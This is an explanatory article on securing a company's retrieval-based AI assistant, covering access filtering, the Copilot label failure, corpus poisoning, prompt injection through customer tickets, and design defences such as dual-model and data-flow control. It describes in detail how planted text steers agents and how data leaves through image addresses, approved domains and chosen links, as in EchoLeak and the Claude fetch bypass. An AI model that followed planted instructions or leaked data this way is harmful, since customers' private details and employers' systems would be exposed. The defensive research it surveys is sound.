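
Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the search ranks passages. In this example, the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about returns is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about staff parking is (−0.6, 0.8). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the products. The returns passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the parking passage scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the returns passage ranks first.

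### Filtering before or after the search

The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source system for checking permissions, describes two ways to apply access rules to a search. In post-filtering, the application searches the whole collection, then removes the results the user may not view before passing the rest to the model. In pre-filtering, it first fetches the list of documents the user may view and searches only those. The documentation describes post-filtering as the most common approach and recommends it when the search returns a manageable number of results.

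Post-filtering works badly for people who may read little. Suppose an employee may read 2% of the documents, and permission is unrelated to how well a document matches the question. Each result then has a 98% chance of being off limits, and the chance that all of the top ten are off limits is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So about 82% of the time, the filter leaves nothing. The assistant reports that it found no information on kettle returns, although a document the employee may read could be in fortieth place. Taking the top 100 results cuts the chance of an empty result to 13%, and getting it below 1% takes about 230. In practice, permission and rank are usually related. People mostly ask about their own work, so the top results are more likely to include documents they may read. But if a junior employee asks about pay, nearly all the best matches may belong to the personnel department.

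Post-filtering can also expose unauthorised text inside the system. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting RAG, cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which retrieving first and filtering later exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. This figure probably refers to exposure to other parts of the system, not to users. According to Liu's summary, Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component, which would include a model that re-ranks the results.

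The survey also cites a test in which row-level security, enforced by the database, reduced leaks between customer organisations from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. However, according to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), pgvector, PostgreSQL's extension for vector search, commonly filters after the search and can return fewer results than the application requested. If the shop uses pgvector with row-level security, hidden passages never leave the database, but the analyst may still get an empty answer.

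Searching under access rules depends on accurate records of who may read what. Some systems try to infer permissions from the text instead. *Protection Is Not One Event* covers a study in which a confidentiality filter caught only 74% of what it should have when the question did not name the project. In another study it covers, defences remained vulnerable after researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' labels.

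### What it costs to filter first

Pre-filtering takes little computation when the user is allowed to read very few documents. *RACORN* (2026) finds that once the system has the list of permitted items, comparing the question with every one of them is the fastest method if permitted items make up less than about 0.5% of the collection. In a collection of 200,000 passages, that means fewer than about 1,000 comparisons.

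With more permitted items, the system needs an index, and an index over the whole collection leads the search through passages the user may not read. The simplest remedy is a separate index for each role, but any passage that several roles share then needs several copies. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, measured this on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 invented users and 100 invented roles:

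| Pattern of permissions | Share an average user may read | Storage with an index per role | Storage with an index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role each | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Business roles, up to three each | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Business roles, up to nine each | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

HoneyBee groups roles into overlapping indexes, as a compromise between a single index and a separate one for each role. When role permissions followed a hierarchy, it answered up to six times as fast as row-level security on a single index and used 1.4 times the storage, with both methods set to find 95% of the right passages. When roles had random permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. When users had up to nine roles, even a full index for each role was hardly faster than filtering after the search, because the filter discarded fewer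 results.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, divide the collection more finely, into blocks of passages with exactly the same readers. They report that with 10% extra storage, their method, Veda, was about 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee on three datasets. In their tests, an index for each role took 5.3 to 15.1 times the storage. They still send a query to one shared index with a filter when the user may read more than 80% of the collection.

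Both teams tested their own methods on permissions they had invented or generated. Storage hardly matters for a company of the shop's size, since a million embeddings of 384 numbers take up about 1.5 gigabytes and even seven copies would fit on a laptop. The shop could keep one index for documents that everyone may read and one for each restricted group. The teams' results are more relevant to large companies with thousands of overlapping groups.

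### Permissions that change after indexing

After the shop withdraws someone's access to a folder, the search index may not reflect the change until it next synchronises. How much work an update takes depends on the design. In HoneyBee, moving a person between roles changes only the table recording which indexes each user searches, while withdrawing a document from a role means deleting it from an index. Han and colleagues warn that removing a role's passages from one large index can break the links between the remaining passages and force a full rebuild.

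In a 2026 conference talk, Corkrean recommended combining a coarse filter with a final permission check, which avoids most of this. The index stores the source document's identifier with each passage. The coarse filter narrows the search, for example by organisation, and the application then checks each remaining passage against the current permissions before the model receives it. The filter should err on the side of admitting too much, because the final check can remove forbidden passages but can't restore permitted ones that the filter excluded.

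Cached answers can bypass even a live access check. If the system saves its answer to the finance director's question about supplier discounts, it may give the analyst the same answer a minute later. The cache therefore has to record which documents the answer used and check each new reader's access to them. At OpenAI, the retrieval service that checks the data agent's access to documents also handles caching, according to Xu and colleagues.

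Summaries raise a further question when their sources have different readers. Suppose the assistant summarises a memo on refunds, which finance and the northern team may read, together with a supplier contract, which finance and the buyers may read. Liu gives such a summary only the readers that all its sources have in common:

readers(summary) = readers(memo) ∩ readers(contract) = finance.

If this rule leaves too few readers, the system can write a separate summary of each source. An administrator can also grant access to one summary, but the grant does not extend to later texts based on it. Revoking access to a source takes effect from the next call to the model.

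Liu tested the rule on an assistant's long-term memory, using 10,000 computer-generated histories of group conversations. None of the 200,000 inputs to the model contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% when the search ignored who the readers were. The rule also raised the share of relevant items among the top five results by 30 percentage points, because forbidden items no longer took up places. The guarantee depends on correctly identifying everyone in the conversation and the source of every item, which is harder with years of old files than with generated histories.

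### Oversharing and failed labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Pass-through access also exposes files that colleagues have shared too widely, such as a folder someone opened to the whole company to save time. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, searches the files, emails and chats that its user has permission to open. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and describes the AI wandering across SharePoint, Microsoft's document store.

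Organisations can add a second layer of rules with Microsoft Purview. Staff or software give a file a sensitivity label such as "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy bars Copilot from processing files with that label. This layer failed in January 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite their confidential label. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January, blamed a "code issue" and began to roll out a fix in early February. According to GMX, the fault occurred even where an organisation had set up a DLP policy.

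Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that, according to Microsoft, nobody gained access to information they could not already see. A notice about the fault also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. The NHS told BBC News that the summaries stayed with the people who had written the emails and that no patient information had been exposed. In terms of the intersection rule, the users' own permissions held, but the organisation's limit on the assistant did not. This is a much smaller failure than showing one employee another's mail, but it still matters to an organisation that had decided to keep certain text away from the model.

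Labels also fail because of how people set them up:

- A label does not block Copilot by itself. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can have the label "Highly Confidential" while no rule for Copilot takes the label into account. Even with a rule, titles and citations can reveal something about the file, and users can upload the text themselves.
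- A new rule may not work at once. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond describes long delays when he tested rules of this kind, so an administrator who tests one immediately may draw the wrong conclusion.
- Rules based on labels miss files without one. Microsoft plans a control that keeps unlabelled files out of answers if its software has already classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release.

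Files that Copilot writes need labels too. Since July 2026, they have received the highest sensitivity label among their sources, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). This is weaker than Liu's rule. If the refund memo and the supplier contract are both "Confidential", the summary is also "Confidential", but unless that label restricts who can open the file, access depends on where the user saves it.

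### What makes a collection approved

Approval often means only that an administrator has connected a folder to the assistant. It should also cover who can add to the folder, because the assistant may present anything in it as fact. The shop's returns policy has one owner in customer service, but 200 people can write in the staff wiki and anyone with an email address can email the support inbox. Until recently, Microsoft gave organisations little control over Copilot's use of external emails. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a new setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material.

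For each document, the shop should record where it came from, who approved it, which version the index contains, who may read it and when it is due for review. The index needs this record for every passage, so that the assistant can show the analyst that the 30-day return period comes from the customer service policy of 4 March and not from a comment on the wiki. If an approved file changes, the new version needs approval too. Otherwise an author could get a harmless page approved and then rewrite it.

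Deleting a withdrawn document's file leaves its passages in the index, and its content may remain in summaries and cached answers. Liu's system handles this by treating an item as current only if all its sources are. If the shop withdrew the old returns policy, every summary based on it would drop out of the search at the same time. This works only if the system recorded the sources when it wrote the summary.

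### Falsehoods planted in the collection

Someone who can add documents can change the assistant's answers without giving the model any instructions. They plant a false statement that the search will find, and the model repeats it. *TRIS* (2026) credits PoisonedRAG with the first systematic demonstration of this attack. Five planted texts for each targeted question were enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

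Later attacks need fewer documents or are harder to detect. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document for each question, which presented a false claim as an update to an older fact. They tested four small open models on 100 questions from each of three public benchmarks, and the models gave the false answer 61% to 91% of the time. However, the main tests searched only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, while the benchmarks' full collections contain 2.7 to 8.8 million documents. The 100 planted documents made up almost half of the smallest set searched. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

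*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it used the full collections. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents for each question, 1,000 in all, which made up 0.011% to 0.037% of each collection. The documents mixed false claims with ordinary text, and they tested them against seven defences. On HotpotQA, a benchmark with 5.2 million documents, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over the defences. On the other two benchmarks, which they tested only with open models, the averages were between 25% and 35%.

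A simple filter that removes documents repeating the user's question cut the success of older attacks to below 12%, but the new attack still succeeded 75.5% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini. The strongest defence, TrustRAG, reduced the new attack's success rate to 23.9% against GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It works partly by removing documents that conflict with what the model learned in training. Jung and colleagues also ran TrustRAG without any attack on questions about invented events, which no model could have learned about in training. It discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. No model learned the shop's returns policy in training either, so a defence of this kind could make the assistant useless for the questions it is meant to answer.

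Filters that screen documents before they enter the index have weaknesses too. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies, cites an attack in which attackers with full knowledge of the detector got up to about 96% of their documents past it. Of the studies surveyed, 108 reported better protection, but researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had set up themselves.

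All these experiments assume that the attacker can add documents, but the shop can directly control who adds them. A large collection offers little protection, because if only three genuine passages mention the return period and the search fetches ten, a handful of planted ones can outnumber them. For settled facts such as return periods and prices, the shop can restrict the search to documents with a named owner. Tickets have to stay open to strangers, so the assistant should treat them as evidence of what customers wrote. If a competitor opens 30 tickets about kettles catching fire, the assistant should say that 30 tickets report fires, link to them and give the creation dates of the customers' accounts.

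## Instructions hidden in the data the assistant reads

A ticket with false reports about kettles misleads the assistant because the model accepts its claims. A ticket can also contain instructions, and the model may follow them. Outsiders wrote much of the shop's internal data. Customers write the tickets, job applicants write the CVs in the personnel folder, and anyone can email the support inbox. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text instructing a recruitment model to approve the candidate for an interview. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a merchant's description of a matcha tea contains a hidden command to delete the users table, and an agent summarising products carries it out.

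The analyst's database role would block that deletion. But the model would still have processed the command, and it can do harm without deleting anything.

### What a planted ticket can do without write access

The shop's planted ticket reaches the model through an ordinary query for last month's northern tickets. When the model writes its next tool call, its input contains the system prompt, the analyst's question and the attacker's paragraph.

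The request in that paragraph, for customers' email addresses in every region, fails because the curated views contain no email column and no southern rows. An attacker who guessed this would ask for something the views do contain, such as the phone numbers, door codes and card details that customers have typed into northern tickets. The role permits the queries needed to search every northern ticket for these details. The attacker would still need a way to get the results out of the conversation.

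The paragraph could also distort the answer, for instance by telling the model to leave out complaints about one supplier's toasters. This requires no further queries and no way to send data out. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models used to produce industrial paperwork, such as customs classifications and chemical hazard labels. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. Attempts to falsify the output had the highest success rate in every task, at 74% to 97%, compared with 61% to 71% for attempts to extract data.

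Finally, the model could end its answer with a link to a fake login page and a note saying the full results are there. The analyst has more reason to trust a link from the company's own assistant than one in a stranger's email.

The analyst may not notice any of this. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026) point out that users mostly see only an agent's final response, so an attack that leaves no trace there can go unnoticed. If the shop's interface shows each query next to the answer, the analyst can at least see that a question about refunds led to a search for door codes, but a missing toaster would be much harder to spot.

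### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated an attack of this kind on Supabase's tool server. As Willison explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and post its contents as a new message in the same ticket. The agent can read the table because its account bypasses row-level security, and it can also write to the ticket, where the attacker can see the tokens.

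Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode, and Willison agreed that this would have removed one way to leak data, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. But he still saw "enormous risk" in giving an agent read-only access to a database, and urged Supabase to warn users about prompt injection much more explicitly.

Two months later, Supabase largely conceded the point in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which describes prompt injection as the "number one concern" even in read-only mode. The company had no reports of a customer losing data this way. It also argued that its tool server does not bypass row-level security. That is true only in the sense that the database kept enforcing its policies, because the account in the demonstration was exempt from them.

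Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead.

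This advice would only partly help the shop. A nightly copy of the tickets also contains the planted paragraph, which can influence the model just as it would in the original. But if the shop removes personal details from the copy, a successful injection exposes less. Supabase also recommends that users approve every tool call, but warns that they will tire of doing so and that part of a call may be off screen.

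### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form, and poorly written code inserts it into a query that the database then runs. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep values separate from commands. The shop's fixed query with blanks for the dates is an example.

David C argues that nothing equivalent exists inside a language model, which only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to some instructions, or mark which parts of its input are data. Both make attacks harder, but they try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model does not inherently make. He therefore thinks that developers may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong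 tool if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Developers who expect an equally clean fix for prompt injection may build systems that depend on one.

However, parameterised queries suggest that if a model cannot separate instructions from data, the software around it can instead keep untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do.

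### Designs for an assistant that writes SQL

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They apply this to ten example systems. One is an agent that answers questions by writing SQL, then writes code in the programming language Python to analyse the results and draw charts. They begin with an unprotected version and consider several additions:

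| Design | Gain | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | Anyone can analyse data without knowing SQL or Python, and the agent can check results and try again | Planted text or a malicious user can make the agent extract or change data, run harmful code or overload the server |
| Plan first, then run the plan without showing the model any data | Text in the database cannot influence the model | The model cannot judge whether the data answers the question, and users can still attack it through their own prompts |
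| Sandbox for the Python code | Contains harmful code without making the agent less useful | Data can still leak through the analysis and charts |
| User approval of every step | A person can stop a suspicious step | Approvals multiply with every question and query, which makes this impractical |
| Automatic checks on everything the model receives and writes | Needs no attention from the user | False alarms, more computing, and attacks written to get past the checks |

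A read-only role would prevent some of the damage listed in the first row, such as changes to data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a sandbox less important for SQL than for Python, because SQL is a more specialised language and databases have their own access controls.

Planning first is the only one of these designs that stops planted text from influencing the model at all, but it has the biggest drawback, because the model never receives the results of its queries and can't correct them. Suppose the shop's nightly job labels refund complaints `refund_request`, but the model writes a query for tickets labeled `refund`. The query finds nothing. If the model received the empty result, it could look up the labels and fix the query. Instead, the assistant wrongly reports that nobody complained about refunds in November. The analyst would probably question that answer, but would be less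 likely to question a ranking that put the lamp first because a single customer had opened 12 tickets.

The shop could recover part of this ability by giving the model facts about the result that cannot contain a sentence, such as the number of rows, the number of empty values, and a code that shows whether the query failed. Full error messages would be unsafe because they can contain text from the rows. An attacker could still influence the number of rows by opening more tickets, but could not use that number to deliver an instruction.

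In a looser version of planning first, the model sees the results of its tool calls but can make only the calls it listed beforehand. If its plan for the shop is to fetch the tickets, match them to orders and write an answer, an instruction hidden in a ticket cannot add a search for door codes, but it can still change the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient if the plan already names one, but it can change the text of the email.

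### Two models in place of one

Someone or something still has to interpret the tickets, because customers describe refund problems in their own words. The dual-model design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, gives this work to a second model. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never processes untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the orchestrator, passes data between them. For the analyst's question, it could work like this:

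1. The privileged model receives the question and writes a query for last month's northern tickets.
2. The orchestrator runs the query and sends each ticket separately to the quarantined model, asking which of five types of complaint it contains.
3. The orchestrator accepts the reply only if it is exactly one of the five labels.
4. Ordinary code matches the labelled tickets to orders and counts the refund complaints for each product.
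5. The privileged model receives the product names, which come from the shop's own catalogue, and the counts. It then writes the answer.

The planted paragraph can now do little more than get its own ticket counted as a refund complaint, which the customer could also do by complaining about a refund. It cannot affect other tickets because the quarantined model receives each one separately, though this means the shop pays for one model call per ticket.

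The protection is weaker if the analyst also wants to read some typical complaints. The quarantined model can pick out sentences, which the orchestrator stores under a name such as `$QUOTES`. The privileged model writes an answer containing that name, and the orchestrator replaces the name with the sentences just before the analyst sees the answer. The privileged model never processes the quotes, but the analyst reads them, and they may include a false claim or a link. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a quarantined model remains open to injection and can disclose anything it has received. The shop should therefore never give the quarantined model other customers' data along with the ticket, and should display quotes as plain text.

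The design suits tasks that someone can break into small steps, each with a short list of possible replies. It works less well for open questions such as "What are customers unhappy about that we haven't noticed?", because a model needs to compare many tickets in full to answer them well. For these, the shop could use a single model with no tools and tell the analyst that strangers wrote the model's source material.

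Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed a more elaborate version, CaMeL, which Supabase recommends to customers who run the whole system themselves, including the model. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a computer program that can call tools and send untrusted text to a quarantined model.

### Data-flow control inside the database

Summers and colleagues object that these design patterns limit agents to queries developers wrote in advance. They would rather let agents run any query and have the database block results that contain untrusted data. Their objection is true of the strictest patterns, but less so of planning first, where the model still writes its own SQL.

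Their method, data-flow control, depends on provenance, the record of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. Suppose the assistant asks how many tickets each product received, and one kettle order, k, has two tickets, t₁ and t₂. The provenance of the kettle's row in the result is:

k × t₁ + k × t₂

The × means the database joined two rows, and the + means it combined the joined rows into one total. A database may process the same query in another order and produce k × (t₁ + t₂). A policy must give the same result either way, so the system checks the policy against the fully expanded form.

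For prompt injection, Summers and colleagues propose that every table have a column called `sanitized`. It is false for anything a user or agent has written, until some check sets it to true. The policy then removes any row of a result if even one of the rows behind it is unsanitised. To enforce this, the system rewrites the query before running it. For the shop's query, the rewritten version would look roughly like this, with the last line added by the system:

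```sql
SELECT o.product, count(*) AS tickets
FROM assistant.northern_orders o
JOIN assistant.northern_tickets t ON t.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY o.product
HAVING bool_and(t.sanitized);
```

Neither the model that wrote the query nor the text in the tickets can change this. But the policy blocks more than it needs to. If just one of the kettle's 40 tickets hasn't passed the check, the kettle disappears from the result without an error. Any customer could temporarily remove a product from the analyst's ranking by opening a ticket. The count contains no ticket text, so it can't carry an instruction. The shop would need a more precise policy that blocks the text but allows counts and fixed labels.

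Rewriting the query is fast because the database does not have to store the provenance. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that storing it can slow queries more than 10,000-fold. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) reports almost no slowdown from rewriting on five database systems, including PostgreSQL. Rewriting was also far faster than asking a language model to check each query and its results against the policies. The method does not yet cover some common kinds of SQL, such as queries for rows that are absent from another table.

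The more serious gap is outside the database. *Environment Steering* (2026) notes that data-flow control was built for single queries and does not naturally represent an agent's work over several steps or text that has passed through a model. If the shop's model reads a hostile ticket and then writes a query for door codes, the database has no record that the ticket prompted the query. The policy therefore has to keep the ticket out of the model's input, which depends on whatever sets `sanitized` to true. Summers and colleagues suggest human approval or an automatic check for certain patterns. Nobody at the shop can approve thousands of tickets a month, and an automatic check may miss an attack.

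### How often injections succeed

Recent models resist injections much better than those of a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in third-party content. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%. OpenAI generated the attacks with an automated attacker it built, and it uses the same approach to train its models. Hidden instructions are harder to resist than a user's own attempts to override the rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that such attempts succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

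Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat's report on a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By 200 attempts, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

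Academic tests mostly cover older or cheaper models, which many companies still use:

- *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded, averaged over the models tested. Newer or larger models were not always safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.
- *I-HITL* (2026) tried three attacks on ten models. Stealing a credential worked at least once against seven of them, as did removing a spending limit. No attack worked against any Claude model. Some of the weaker models tried to carry out a more complicated attack but failed, so a low success rate can partly reflect a lack of skill.
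- *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested injections that tamper with the user's task, which is close to what a distorted answer requires. With no defence, they succeeded between 11.1% of the time, against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 23.2%, against DeepSeek V3.1. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text in the prompt, lowered these rates only to 8.1% and 22.1%. It made no difference for Kimi K2.5.

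These rates cannot be compared with one another because each test used its own attacks and its own definition of success. They also do not show how likely a break-in is at any particular company. Many of the tests involved agents with tools for coding, browsing or payments, which the shop's assistant does not have. The high rates for falsified documents may be a better guide to its main weakness, since every assistant can write an answer.

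### Whether imperfect filters are worth having

Even a defence that misses only 0.21% of attacks can fail against repeated attempts. If each hostile ticket had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who opened 100 tickets would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who opened 1,000 would have an 88% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist a close copy, and a clever new version may work nearly every time. Averages like OpenAI's are little help in predicting which kind of attack the shop will face.

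This is why many security researchers consider filters and training insufficient. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. It argues only that more robust models are not enough on their own, so they could still serve as one layer among several.

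Filters can also remove genuine messages. A customer may innocently write "ignore my previous message and send the refund to my new card", which looks much like an attack. If the shop receives 4,000 tickets a month and its filter wrongly removes 1% of them, the analyst loses 40 genuine tickets, and refund complaints may be overrepresented among them. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an instruction.

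Even so, the shop has good reason to use a filter. An attacker who opens a ticket does not see the analyst's answer, so they cannot easily tell which attempts worked unless data gets out. They can practise on the same public model, but not on the shop's own prompt, views and filter. Blocked attempts also warn the shop. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their failed attempts may show up before one succeeds. If someone checks the log, they can easily find a customer who has opened 30 tickets addressed to AI systems.

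Whether a filter that misses a few percent of attacks is acceptable depends on what one successful attack can do. If tickets reach only a quarantined model that chooses among five labels, a missed attack adds one wrong complaint to the count. The shop should not rely on a filter to protect a model that reads tickets and can also query every customer's messages and put a link in its answer, because one missed attack could expose thousands of people.

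## How data can leave an assistant that cannot write

Suppose a planted ticket gets past the shop's filter, and the model collects the door codes customers typed into northern tickets. The attacker gains nothing until the codes leave the shop. Preventing this last step is an old problem in computer science. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program on confidential data and be sure that it passes nothing to anyone else.

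A leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence. Lampson noted that a program could leak data by remembering it until the program's owner next ran it, writing it to a file the owner can open, or sending it in a message. It could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services. Even a program that only reads files could send signals by opening and closing them, because other programs can detect when a file is in use. A program could also signal by varying how hard it makes the computer work, which Lampson called a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

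The simplest safe rule is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program call only programs that are trusted or also confined, and that the person running it control what goes into every remaining channel. If that is too burdensome, they can limit how much data a channel carries.

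The shop's assistant has to produce an answer, so there is always one channel through which data can leave. Lampson's rules therefore apply to every program that handles the answer, including the analyst's browser.

### Why fetching something also sends something

The address of an image, or of any web page the assistant requests, can carry customers' data to an attacker's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a site receives the full address of every request, and that many sites log it. A tool that only reads web pages can therefore send data, such as a door code, to an attacker.

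*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) lists the routes by which results reach an attacker: the answer itself, web requests, name lookups, email, posts on collaboration platforms, and links that the user clicks. A ban on writing should stop the assistant from sending email or posting to outside platforms, but the other routes need separate controls.

### Links and images in the answer

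*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by security researchers at Aim Labs, that let an outsider extract internal data through an image in an answer. Copilot could read the emails and files that its user could open, but it could not send email on its own. The outsider sent an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, its search could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The model then followed the instructions and added an image to its answer, with internal data in the image's address. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out without a click.

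The attack got past three Microsoft defenses: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove external links from answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved domains. The browser rule failed because the approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on request. The browser contacted that service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

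Aim Labs reported the flaw privately after building a working demonstration in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the flaw was disclosed publicly in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun removing some links and images from external content before Copilot processes it. They also recommend marking external text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Those measures would again make the shop's safety depend on the model, unlike a change to how answers appear on screen.

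The shop can display every answer as plain text, so the browser fetches nothing. If the analyst wants to open a ticket, the model can write the ticket's number, and ordinary software can check that the ticket exists and create a link to it in the shop's own system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise preventing leaks through links in an agent's output. The analyst loses clickable web links and embedded pictures, but the shop's software can still draw charts from the numbers.

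### Lists of allowed destinations

According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in isolation, a list of allowed domains is the common way to limit where an agent can connect. EchoLeak is one of several cases in which such a list failed. Willison (2026) has collected others:

- The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. An attacker could therefore make it submit the contents of private emails to the attacker's own form.
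- Salesforce's list for its AI agent still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales leads.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own programming interface. Researchers showed that an attacker with an account there could make the agent upload a user's files to that account.
- The default list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that records incoming requests and shows them to whoever set up the recording.

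In each case the agent contacted an approved domain, but an outsider could read what arrived there. The shop should approve a destination only after checking whether it forwards requests, stores data for strangers or lets anyone open an account. It must also remove domains it no longer uses. Its assistant needs no external images, so the list of approved image domains can be empty.

### Web search and fetch tools

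The analyst may want to know whether a kettle with many complaints has also been recalled, which would require a web tool. OpenAI's agents check the whole address instead of just the domain. They can load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. An address that an attacker has just built to include a customer's door code should not be in the crawler's index. If the address is missing, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. OpenAI prefers this to a list of trusted sites because those sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and because people learn to click through frequent warnings.

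Search terms can also contain private data. OpenAI says it applies the same protection to searches by its Deep Research agent. When the software detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

Anthropic similarly restricted Claude's fetch tool to addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul got around this with a website that had a separate link for each letter. Text on the site instructed Claude to find its user's profile by following the links, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. In July 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic had closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

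Claude leaked the private data through its choice of which links to request, although none of those links contained private data when the attacker wrote them. A choice among n addresses can carry log₂ n bits. With 26 addresses, one for each letter, that is about 4.7 bits per request, and an eight-letter name takes eight requests. With 1,000 addresses, each request can carry three digits.

The same method could work under OpenAI's rule if the attacker's pages were already in the public index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address twice in a session. This would slow leaks but still allow small ones. The post also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know to apply the check to new features.

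The shop could limit the channel, as Lampson suggested, by allowing three page loads per question. But with 1,000 pages to choose from, three loads can carry nine digits, enough for two four-digit door codes. It would be safer to use a separate assistant that can search the web but has no access to tickets. The analyst can then ask it about recalls without including customer data.

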